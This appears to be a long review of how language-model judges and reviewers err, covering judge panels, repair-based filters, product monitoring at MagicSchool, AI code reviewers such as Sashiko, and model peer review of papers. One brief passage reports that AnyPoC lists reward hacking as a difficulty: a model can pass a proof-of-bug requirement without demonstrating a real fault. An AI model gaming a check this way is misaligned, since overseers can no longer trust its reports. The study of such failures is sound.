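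Many of these labels are debatable. On the six datasets with several human raters, the raters were unanimous on only 5 of pplx-decider's 72 errors and 10 of Jev's. But disputed labels cannot be the whole explanation. On a separate set of medical answers, physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when 10 were expected.

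A jury of the three language models, which took their middle grade or majority verdict, did not outscore the best single judge among those models and Jev on any of nine datasets, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Adding a decision model to the jury did not make it significantly more accurate than the best single judge. On most of the graded datasets, all four judges were wrong together on 17% to 32% of items, and choosing among their verdicts cannot correct those errors.

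A second judge can still save money. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepted a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model in the same low-priced tier. The system gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, but on most datasets it could roughly match the best language model for less than half the cost.

### A veto for lenient judges

A majority vote misses bad work when most judges accept it. Jain and colleagues had 14 judges assess feedback on students' code, and the judges passed most of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of it. A veto, which flagged feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, worked better. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and flagged 4.5% of the valid feedback.

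Lowering the required number of votes further, to one, would have caught 74% of the invalid feedback (every judge missed the other 26%), but it would also have flagged up to 42% of the valid feedback. Requiring all 14 votes would have caught just 2% of the invalid feedback. With the veto, the 14 judges separated valid from invalid feedback only slightly better than a single judge did, with a d′ of about 1.20 compared with the 1.08 calculated earlier.

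Jain and colleagues chose the number four because it gave the best estimates of how much of each system's feedback was valid. For the six systems with human labels, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The estimates are accurate partly because errors cancel out. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would pass about 52 of them and wrongly flag about 42 valid ones. The estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, although almost two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

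A panel's accuracy also depends on how it counts missing votes. Judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, usually because of formatting mistakes. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so each missing vote counted against the feedback. Its largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired most of these failures. The veto counted only votes against the feedback, so missing votes affected it much less.

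For more accurate estimates, Jain and colleagues fitted a correction to human labels. It uses the same equation as the correction for a single judge's pass rate, but for many judges and systems at once. They used 196 pass rates, one for each combination of 14 systems and 14 judges, to estimate 42 unknown values together: each system's share of valid feedback, and each judge's acceptance rates for valid and invalid feedback. The fitting procedure also penalised estimates that departed from the human labels. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one system, the method matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement over the veto, but the veto's 2.8 points was its largest error across six systems, which is a stricter measure than an average.

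The correction improves the overall estimate but doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it cannot filter individual flags. It also assumes that a judge behaves the same way for every system, which Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen contradicts. The correction needs labels, and the researchers spent about 200 hours labeling the feedback from five systems.

### Testing the proposed repair

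Jin and Chen found a use for the repairs that judges propose when they reject a program. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter runs both the original program and the repair on the benchmark's tests, and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates from the task description. It has four outcomes:

1. If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the repair made no detectable difference, and the filter accepts the original.
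2. If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also accepts the original.
3. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
4. If both fail, the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in the prompt. If this does not settle the matter, the rejection stands.

In the earlier example, a program returns every word with more than four letters. A judge rejects it because the output repeats a word, and the judge's repair removes the repeat. If a test includes a sentence with a repeated long word, the original program passes and the repair fails, so the filter overturns the rejection.

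The table shows the averages for the study's five models with the repair prompt.

| Benchmark | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

On HumanEval, the average rates correspond to a rise in d′ from 1.67 to 2.67, so the filter improved the separation of buggy programs from correct ones as well as moving the threshold. Misses increased slightly because the tests sometimes did not trigger the bug in a program that a judge had correctly rejected. The filter never examines programs that the judge accepted, so it cannot reduce misses.

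Farrag reran the filter with the six newer models. The filter overturned 62 of 195 apparent false alarms on Python programs, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised the miss rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. For 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, that means about 3.5 fewer false alarms and 0.04 more misses.

The filter can work without hidden benchmark tests, which a reviewer would not have. When Farrag used only the examples printed in the task descriptions, the false-alarm rate was still 8.6%. Most of the benefit came from comparing the outputs of the original program and the repair. In 39 of the 62 overturned rejections, the two programs behaved identically on every generated input.

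The filter also showed that some of the judges' rejections were correct. In 82 of the 195 cases, the repair and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some input. The task description allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the repair's output in 57 of them and the original program's in 2. When Farrag left out the programs with confirmed defects, the filter overturned 30 of the remaining 58 rejections. It therefore removed about half of the probable false alarms, rather than the third calculated from the original labels.

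This method requires at least one more model call to generate the inputs, and a safe place to run unfamiliar code. It also applies only to tasks where running the work can settle the question, which excludes most essays and legal answers.

### Which checks add information

Checks on a reported fault differ in whether they supply anything that the first judge did not have.

| Check | New evidence | What gets through |
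|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same judge | None | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Another model with the same material | None | Mistakes the models share |
| A quotation that a program looks up | Whether the quoted text exists | Real quotations that do not show the fault |
| Tests run on the work | How the work behaves on those inputs | Faults on other inputs and wrong expected results |

Running the same judge again removes only the flags that arose by chance. In Farrag's data, the same judge gave a second verdict after 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and it accepted the program in only 28 of those cases.

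A second model that reads the same documents may be no more reliable than the first. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a model used documentation to filter automatically generated bug reports. Real bugs made up 30.77% of the reports it kept, compared with 28.20% of all the reports. The researchers then turned to evidence from running the code, using bugs that developers had already fixed as a reference.

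A second check is more useful when it makes a different kind of mistake from the first. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as a filter for warnings from static analysers, conventional programs that search code for patterns associated with bugs. Language models can read the context that these analysers largely ignore. The best method classified 93–94% of the warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some warnings.

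Checking a judge's quotation against the code can reveal that the judge objected to code that does not exist, one of the mistakes Crupi and colleagues found. Quotations help much less when the judge misreads real text. Brown and colleagues used a second pass to overturn "fail" verdicts that cited no specific observed failure, but it barely reduced the harm done by a misleading note.

Test results help most when they decide the verdict directly. Farrag also tried showing judges how a program performed on the examples in its task description. This lowered false alarms by 1.5 percentage points and misses by 0.5. After the label corrections, the effect on false alarms was too small to distinguish from zero. The examples may not have tested what the judges objected to.

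*AnyPoC* (2026) therefore requires a program that demonstrates each bug a model reports in a large software system. The paper lists reward hacking as a difficulty, meaning that a model can satisfy this requirement without showing a real fault. For example, a program that expects the wrong behaviour can fail even when the code is correct.

### More roles or a larger model

More computation may help a judge use the same evidence better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 claims from AVeriTeC. For each claim, every procedure received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more.

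The most elaborate procedure was a "Tribunal". One model run proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation, and another looked for counter-evidence. A program checked that the quotations existed. An auditor then read each quotation without knowing which side had offered it, and the program counted a finding only if the auditor agreed with the proposer. If no findings remained, the Tribunal abstained, which the study scored as "not enough evidence".

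| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Claims decided | Share of decisions that were right | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| Five votes by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |

The models were versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters. Tokens are the words and word fragments they processed. A claim counts as decided if it received any verdict other than "not enough evidence".

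Taking five votes, with the passages in a different order each time, raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but used about five times as many tokens. The Tribunal did worse than a single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. It did better as a second check, where its verdict replaced the judge's only if it reached one. This produced 195 correct verdicts, almost the same as five votes, with similar token use.

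When the 27B judge decided, it was right more often than the 9B judge, but it decided much less often. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge answered "supported", which matched the dataset's label, while the 27B judge answered "not enough evidence". This looks more like a stricter standard of evidence than poorer reading, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. The result does not show that larger judges are worse in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off reasoning for all the models.

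Giving the roles to different models did not make their errors independent. The 27B Qwen judge and a judge from another family, Gemma 4 31B, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Using a Gemma auditor instead of a Qwen one did not make the Tribunal's verdicts detectably more reliable. The Tribunal's outcome depended mainly on the auditor. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models had proposed the findings.

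The quotation check also passed a finding that was irrelevant to the claim. One test withheld the relevant evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The 9B models quoted the passage as evidence against the claim, the program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". When the 27B model was the auditor, the Tribunal abstained.

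The Tribunal helped most when its auditor was less cautious than the judge it was checking. Pairing 27B proposers with a 9B auditor raised the 27B judge's correct verdicts from 156 to 186, though every version of the Tribunal overturned six to eight correct verdicts. The 9B judge alone also got 186 correct, and took 46 seconds per claim instead of about 259.

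## False alarms in product monitoring and code review

When a model judge monitors a live product or reviews real code, someone has to read what it flags. Companies and open-source projects therefore have to decide how many false alarms people have time to check, and how many real faults they are willing to miss to keep that number down. MagicSchool and OpenAI both chose fewer flags. Linux kernel developers have argued publicly about the same choice since March 2026.

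### MagicSchool's flood of flags

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes how MagicSchool monitors its AI tools for schools, which include lesson planners and chatbots for teachers and students. Each of the company's model judges, which it calls evaluators, checks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off in the middle. The judge returns a pass or a fail, with a reason. A fail sends the case to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs changing. It doesn't block anything, because these checks run separately from the product's live moderation.

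Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine every failure, and it did not confirm 94% of them. That leaves about 8,400 confirmed failures, or roughly one in 300 checks. An analyst reviewing all the reported failures would have seen about 16 unconfirmed ones for every confirmed one. The second model may have been wrong in some cases, and it did not re-examine any passes, so this review doesn't show how many problems the evaluators missed.

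One false alarm occurred when a vendor upgraded the judge model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real collapse in accuracy. Scoring a fixed set of responses before and after each change of judge would expose such a shift sooner.

MagicSchool made three changes across 21 evaluators. One was to require unanimity, so a case enters the main queue only if every run of the same judge fails it. Sixteen evaluators use three to five runs, and the other five use one. Runs stop at the first pass, which reduces cost. If a judge wrongly fails a sound response 10% of the time and its runs are independent, a five-run panel averages about 1.1 runs per sound response. Cases with split votes go on a separate, lower-priority list.

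The company also chose a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles 12 evaluators, including most of those for tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles eight, including those for maths errors and malformed responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 handles one. The best model often depended on the number of runs, so the team chose the model and the number of runs together.

Finally, MagicSchool softened 17 of the 21 rubrics. In ten, the judge must now pass any judgment call. In six, the problem must dominate the response, so a single instance is not enough. In eleven, the judge now assesses the response as a whole. Previously, it could fail the response for any one item on a checklist, and a long checklist, like a repeated search, gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

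The four evaluators for the most serious failures, such as mishandling a student in crisis, do not require the problem to dominate the response. Such a requirement could let a long reply pass even if it contained a dangerous sentence.

The table shows the combined effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
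| False alarms among them | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The fall in false alarms is too large to doubt, but the rise in real failures is much less certain. MagicSchool audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. If the first audit wrongly dismissed 1% of the flags it called false, the evaluators originally found about 64 real failures and found fewer after the changes.

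The gain in precision is also uneven. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were truncated or malformed responses. Only 13 of the other 58 flags (22%) were correct, and all 20 flags for incomplete responses were false.

MagicSchool applied the three changes together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The team also chose its settings using the same cases it tested on, so the results are probably better than they would be on new cases. The method worked less well for five further evaluators, which check whether a response followed long sets of instructions that differ from one conversation to the next. Their best versions still flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for the other 21. MagicSchool now thinks it is more productive to build a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

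### What the severe cases test

A judge that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms. To check that its evaluators still caught failures, MagicSchool wrote 570 synthetic ones, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. Each was meant to be unmistakable, and people reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. Before the changes, each evaluator caught between 73.3% and 100% of its failures. Afterwards, the evaluators caught all 570.

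This is a useful check that the judges still work, but it does not measure how many failures they catch in real traffic. Requiring unanimity reduces detection most for moderate failures, which the set leaves out. Suppose a single run flags a severe failure 99.5% of the time and a moderate one 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, a unanimous five-run panel would flag the severe failure 97.5% of the time, but the moderate one only 17% of the time.

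For the four most serious kinds of failure, a setting was adopted only if it also caught every severe case, so their perfect scores partly result from this selection. The samples are also small, so 12 detections out of 12 are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, and 79 out of 79 with one as low as 95.4%.

The paper defends the trade-off by arguing that analysts' attention is the scarce resource, but says the unanimity rule would be wrong for live moderation. An analyst who misses one example of a recurring fault may see the next one, but there may be no second chance to notice a student in danger.

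### OpenAI's reviewer and the meaning of an ignored comment

OpenAI also let its automated code reviewer miss some faults so that developers wouldn't abandon it over false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues add that even a correct comment, such as one about a typo in a researcher's personal notebook, may not be worth the time it takes to read. Teams can instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical faults, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between.

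Some of the improvement came from models getting better at telling real faults from sound code. Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further.

Authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% on pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53% on those written by people. Outside the company, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day in October 2025. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments there were positive, but this figure excludes everyone who didn't react.

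None of these figures measures the reviewer's precision, because a developer's response doesn't show whether a comment was correct. A developer may leave the code alone because the comment was wrong, because it was right but trivial, or because nobody read it. Developers can also change sound code just to satisfy a reviewer. The table separates these cases.

| Comment | Is the fault real? | Likely response |
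|---|---|---|
| Valid and important | Yes | A fix |
| Valid but trivial | Yes, but not worth the time | A fix or nothing |
| About older code | Yes, but the author did not cause it | A separate fix or nothing |
| Invalid | No | Nothing, or a needless change |
| Ignored | Unknown | Nothing |

A developer who works on Linux at Microsoft and blogs as bexelbie tried to define a false positive as a review comment that leads to no change in the code, but dropped the definition because two people who discuss code and leave it unchanged may both understand it better afterwards. When the reviewer is a model, the person still has to check the claim, but the model does not learn from the exchange. An invalid comment from a model is therefore more likely to waste time without any benefit than the same comment from a colleague.

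One way around the problem is to compare a model's comments with known faults. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A model extracted the changes that human reviewers had asked for, and the benchmark tests whether a generated review covers them. The automated scoring agreed with human judgment about 90% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that current tools do not perform well enough and find functional errors more easily than problems such as outdated documentation. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by up to 43.67% when a model merged several reviews and discarded the doubtful points. That score does not show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Human reviewers also miss faults, so a model's comment can be right and still match nothing in the reference. The researchers tried to reduce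 this problem by searching for issues the original reviewers had overlooked.

Code reviewers tuned for precision can miss many issues. In October 2026, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, looked up the results of ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for code reviewers. The top entry, a version of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, had a precision of 87.8% but found 26% of the confirmed issues. If each correct comment covers one issue, the reviewer would raise about 4 false alarms and miss 74 issues for every 100 confirmed issues.

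Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a different standard. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), the team looks for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or reverts, where developers undo a change. This avoids classifying every comment. But a missed bug shows up only after it has caused trouble, so a rare and serious one could go unnoticed for a long time.

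### The dispute over Sashiko

Sashiko is a model-based reviewer for the Linux kernel, built by a team at Google. It reads patches (proposed changes) and the surrounding code. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

Sashiko's documentation reports that, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent bug fixes. It suggests that this is in some sense better than human reviewers, who had let all of these bugs through. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers because the test includes only bugs that reached the kernel, and none that they caught. The test also contains no correct patches, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. In a message to the kernel mailing list, Gushchin (2026) himself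 asked for better benchmarks of false positives, including a vetted set of correct changes.

In March 2026 Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory-management code, said he would not accept a set of patches until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko. Morton (2026) argued that the first rule of kernel development is "don't add bugs", and that a hit rate of 50% easily justifies the time spent checking. If the checks meant merging less code with fewer bugs, he considered that a good trade.

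Morton then counted replies to messages in which he had mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases, authors agreed that their patches needed changes, and in 2 they said no changes were needed. One reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 messages had no reply yet. Morton called this a really high hit rate.

Stoakes (2026), one of the maintainers who review memory-management patches, interpreted the same numbers differently. With the 10 unanswered messages included, the rate is 22 of 35, or about 63%. A review also counts as a hit if even one of its comments is right, but the patch author has to deal with all of them. In Stoakes's experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

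Morton's impression leaves out the unanswered messages, while Stoakes's 63% counts them as failures. With 15 unanswered, the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

The two men's figures are also compatible. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), bexelbie extracted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, an average of 2.3 per review. If each comment has an independent 50% chance of being right, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. Sashiko could therefore help most authors even if half its comments were wrong.

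Stoakes objected mainly to the requirement to answer everything, and was already using Sashiko as an aid. The objections were practical:

- A newcomer might rewrite a patch again and again to satisfy invented complaints.
- Sashiko might contradict a human maintainer.
- A second run often raises new points, so a patch might never be finished.
- Some complaints are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, which adds to the work of people who are already overloaded.

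InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code.

Stoakes proposed that the maintainers of each part of the memory-management code decide how to use Sashiko, and that they consider only its critical and high-severity findings, if checking them doesn't take too long. In another message, Stoakes said that human reviewers who stay with the project generally become more reliable, while a model can keep producing comments indefinitely that others have to check.

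Roman Gushchin, the Google engineer who works on Sashiko, agreed in the same exchange that nobody should have to address every point a model raises, but thought it reasonable to address the severe ones. He asked whether developers would prefer a reviewer that is always right but misses more bugs, and said a system that found every bug and was wrong 20% of the time would be attractive. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that. In an earlier message, Gushchin had said that one set of kernel-review prompts strongly favoured avoiding false positives and so missed real issues, though he had no hard data on how many.

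### Developers disagree about the error rate itself

Two months later, kernel developers disagreed even more about how often Sashiko was right. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) objected to the system marking patches as "reviewed", which in the kernel is a formal statement of opinion. He put its false positives at roughly 80–90%. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that roughly 80–90% of the comments he had seen were true. Roeck had seen Sashiko find many real bugs, including some in patches that people had already approved, and trusted its feedback more than human reviews.

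The two developers gave impressions, not counts, and may be describing different things. They work on different patches, and one person may count a correct but trivial comment as noise while another counts it as a hit. Matthew Brost, who works on graphics code, put the hit rate at about half but found even the misses useful for questioning a patch's assumptions. Morton replied that "a lot less than 50%" would still be acceptable because keeping bugs out of Linux mattered so much.

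The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, first tried Sashiko with its reviews going only to a patch's authors and the maintainer. According to Tso (2026), they found the false-positive rate low enough to ask for the reviews to go to their whole mailing list. Tso compared Sashiko to an earlier testing bot from Intel, which kernel developers accepted because its reports were useful and contained little noise.

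In July, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said that AI is a tool, and "clearly a useful one", according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026). His view does not settle whether authors must respond to AI reviews. A maintainer can find Sashiko useful and still agree with Laurent Pinchart. In the thread that Kozlowski started, Pinchart said that each maintainer should decide how much such reviews are worth, and he strongly opposed forcing authors to act on them.

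### What a false alarm costs the reader

The disagreement about the error rate matters because the checking time per real bug is the time per comment divided by the precision. If a comment takes 20 minutes to check, finding each real bug takes about 24 minutes of checking at a precision of 85%, in the middle of Roeck's range. It takes 40 minutes at 50%, and more than two hours at 15%, in the middle of Kozlowski's range.

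The strength of Morton's argument is that even two hours is worth spending on a bug that could corrupt data on millions of machines. For a misleading code comment, 24 minutes may be too much. Authors and maintainers also spend the time, while most of the benefit goes to the people who run Linux. A rule that counts only bugs therefore looks better to someone responsible for the whole kernel than to someone with a full inbox.

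Developers of older tools aimed for much higher precision. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion that the reader mirabilos started on the Linux news site LWN, another reader summarised an article about Coverity, a conventional program that searches code for bugs. Its developers aimed to keep false reports below 20% and considered more than 30% definitely bad. They found that people dismissed the tool if the first few reports were wrong, and that an obviously stupid report did particular damage.

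By that standard, Stoakes's estimate of 50% for Sashiko is far too low. Another reader argued that a higher error rate is acceptable for a model because it interprets names and looks up related code. He or she said that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one set of patches. The first reader answered that a false report takes the same time to dismiss whatever kind of tool produced it.

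False alarms may not always make people careless. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* cites research on product warnings that found false alarms can make people more vigilant. However, consumers do not have to investigate each warning, so the finding may not apply to analysts or maintainers.

False alarms can also lead developers to introduce bugs. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), another LWN discussion, one reader pointed out that a reviewer could catch half of all bugs and still make the code worse if its other comments persuaded developers to add new bugs. A second reader, Paf, thought the worry was overblown because Paf had never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong. But some of the repairs that judges suggested for correct programs in Farrag's study did not work, so the danger is real at least for proposed fixes.

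In the LWN comment *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) described a correct finding from Sashiko that came with confusing solutions. The developer often learned something from rejecting false positives, but understood why people short of time would not.

### Older bugs and unsolicited reports

Some valid findings are a burden because they reach the wrong person. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it also reports bugs that the patch's author did not introduce. In bexelbie's sample, about 9% of findings were explicitly about such older bugs. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average.

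The same data do not support the suspicion that annoyance also came from Sashiko sending the same complaint to one author after another. Across 16 parts of the kernel, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a repeat. The sorting relied on phrases in the reviews, such as "not introduced by this patch", and bexelbie did not check whether the findings were correct.

Reports about older code can be valuable when someone has time for them. In May 2026 Kiryl Shutsemau, a kernel developer at Meta, submitted fixes for six existing bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing a new feature. The fixes were originally part of the feature's patches, but reviewers asked for them separately. These six reports could have looked like false alarms under the definition that bexelbie rejected, which counts a report as a success only if it leads to a change in the patch itself.

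Maintainers also receive unsolicited reports and patches that people produced with a model. The sender puts in very little effort and the maintainer does the checking, which is the asymmetry Stoakes described. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quoted the departing reviewer as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". The reviewer was complaining about model-written patches, not Sashiko's reviews, but both take up the same people's time.

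There are also signs of improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, from the same month, reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. A bug report with a working fix gives a maintainer something to test, but someone still has to check that the bug was real and that the fix does not cause another.

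## Model reviewers of scientific papers

A model that reviews a scientific paper can be too harsh and too generous in the same review. Conferences ask reviewers to list a paper's weaknesses, so a model will usually find some even in an excellent paper, and a few may be false alarms. A model can also give a high overall score to a paper with serious faults.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, counted the comments that review systems made on machine-learning papers. OpenAIReview, an open-source system running on GPT-5.5, averaged 22 comments on papers that were poorly rated, rarely cited or rejected, and still averaged 16 on papers that were highly rated, highly cited or prize-winning.

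*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, made both kinds of error when reviewing 165 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including a group that human reviewers had scored 3.4. They caught only 12.1% of 145 errors that Alharbi had inserted, or 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone also described figures that the models had never received.

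### How generous the scores are

Some newer models give less generous scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports the scores that three newer models gave to 300 ICLR submissions, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. The table shows the median scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

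| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini scored rejected papers, posters and talks higher than the human reviewers did. The other two models scored rejected papers and posters much as the human reviewers did, but gave talks lower scores. None of the models' scores distinguished posters from talks. The comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference considered their scores when making its decisions. Each human score is also an average over several reviewers, while each model reviewed a paper once.

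Models inflate the scores of weak papers the most. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), ICLR papers with an average human score of 3.5 got a higher score from a model in 98% of cases, by 2.5 points on average. As with the essay marks, chance in the human scores probably explains part of this gap, but 2.5 points seems too large to be chance alone.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, and used vocabulary to estimate which reviewers had help from a language model. Reviews written with such help were more lenient towards weaker papers. The researchers also generated reviews entirely with a model, and the scores in these were too similar to separate good papers from bad. Human reviewers who used a model were much less lenient than the fully generated reviews, so they apparently corrected some of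 the model's leniency.

### Finding inserted errors

A score does not show whether a model noticed a particular fault. To test this, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML. Each alteration had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. A series of filters removed trivial edits, leaving 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain an error.

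| Model | Error in first 3 passages | Error in first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with ten attempts, the best model missed the error in 61% of cases. To get the extra detections from the longer list, a reader would also have had to check more than three times as many passages.

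Models from 2026 have done better on other sets of inserted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers. With a long, detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of those in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. Seven of the errors, all deletions, were missed by every system. One deletion removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. To notice a deletion like this, a reviewer has to know that the statement should be there, whereas a wrong number can be found by comparing it with another.

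These detection rates cannot show how many false alarms the models raised, because a flag that matches no inserted error may point to a real error already in the paper, as happened in Selvam and Ghosh's audit. Even when GPT-5 found the inserted error in *FLAWS*, most of its ten passages pointed elsewhere. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers to make existing errors less likely, but peer review does not remove every error. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked the ones that did not match an inserted error.

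For the same reason, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* treats its count of false alarms as an upper limit. It tested verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers and had models and programs check the resulting flags. They report a "false-positive rate" below 10% for most systems, meaning that fewer than 10% of the flags were false (a precision above 90%). This differs from the false-alarm rate as defined here, and it can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false alarms. On the machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

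The true shares of false flags may be higher, because a model first selected the clear criticisms from each review and left out the tentative ones, and flags that the checkers found ambiguous did not count as false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But the mathematics module of Skepthical, the researchers' own review system, checked these flags, and no person confirmed its verdicts.

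### Confirmed errors in published papers

Human checks of the flags give more direct evidence. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from two runs of GPT-5. The first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and the second tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. The researchers examined each one and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. On average, the checker found about four real mistakes and raised one false alarm per paper.

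The researchers were assessing their own checker. They sampled only papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision may be lower on papers with fewer mistakes. The checker also missed 40% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into their own papers.

This result is hard to reconcile with the poor record of mathematical flags in Zubeldia and colleagues' study. About 54% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported across all their papers were mathematical. If the same share of the 316 reported mistakes were mathematical, at most 31% of those could have been false alarms, even if every false alarm was mathematical. The second GPT-5 run may have removed many false alarms, or Zubeldia and colleagues' automatic check may have rejected some valid flags.

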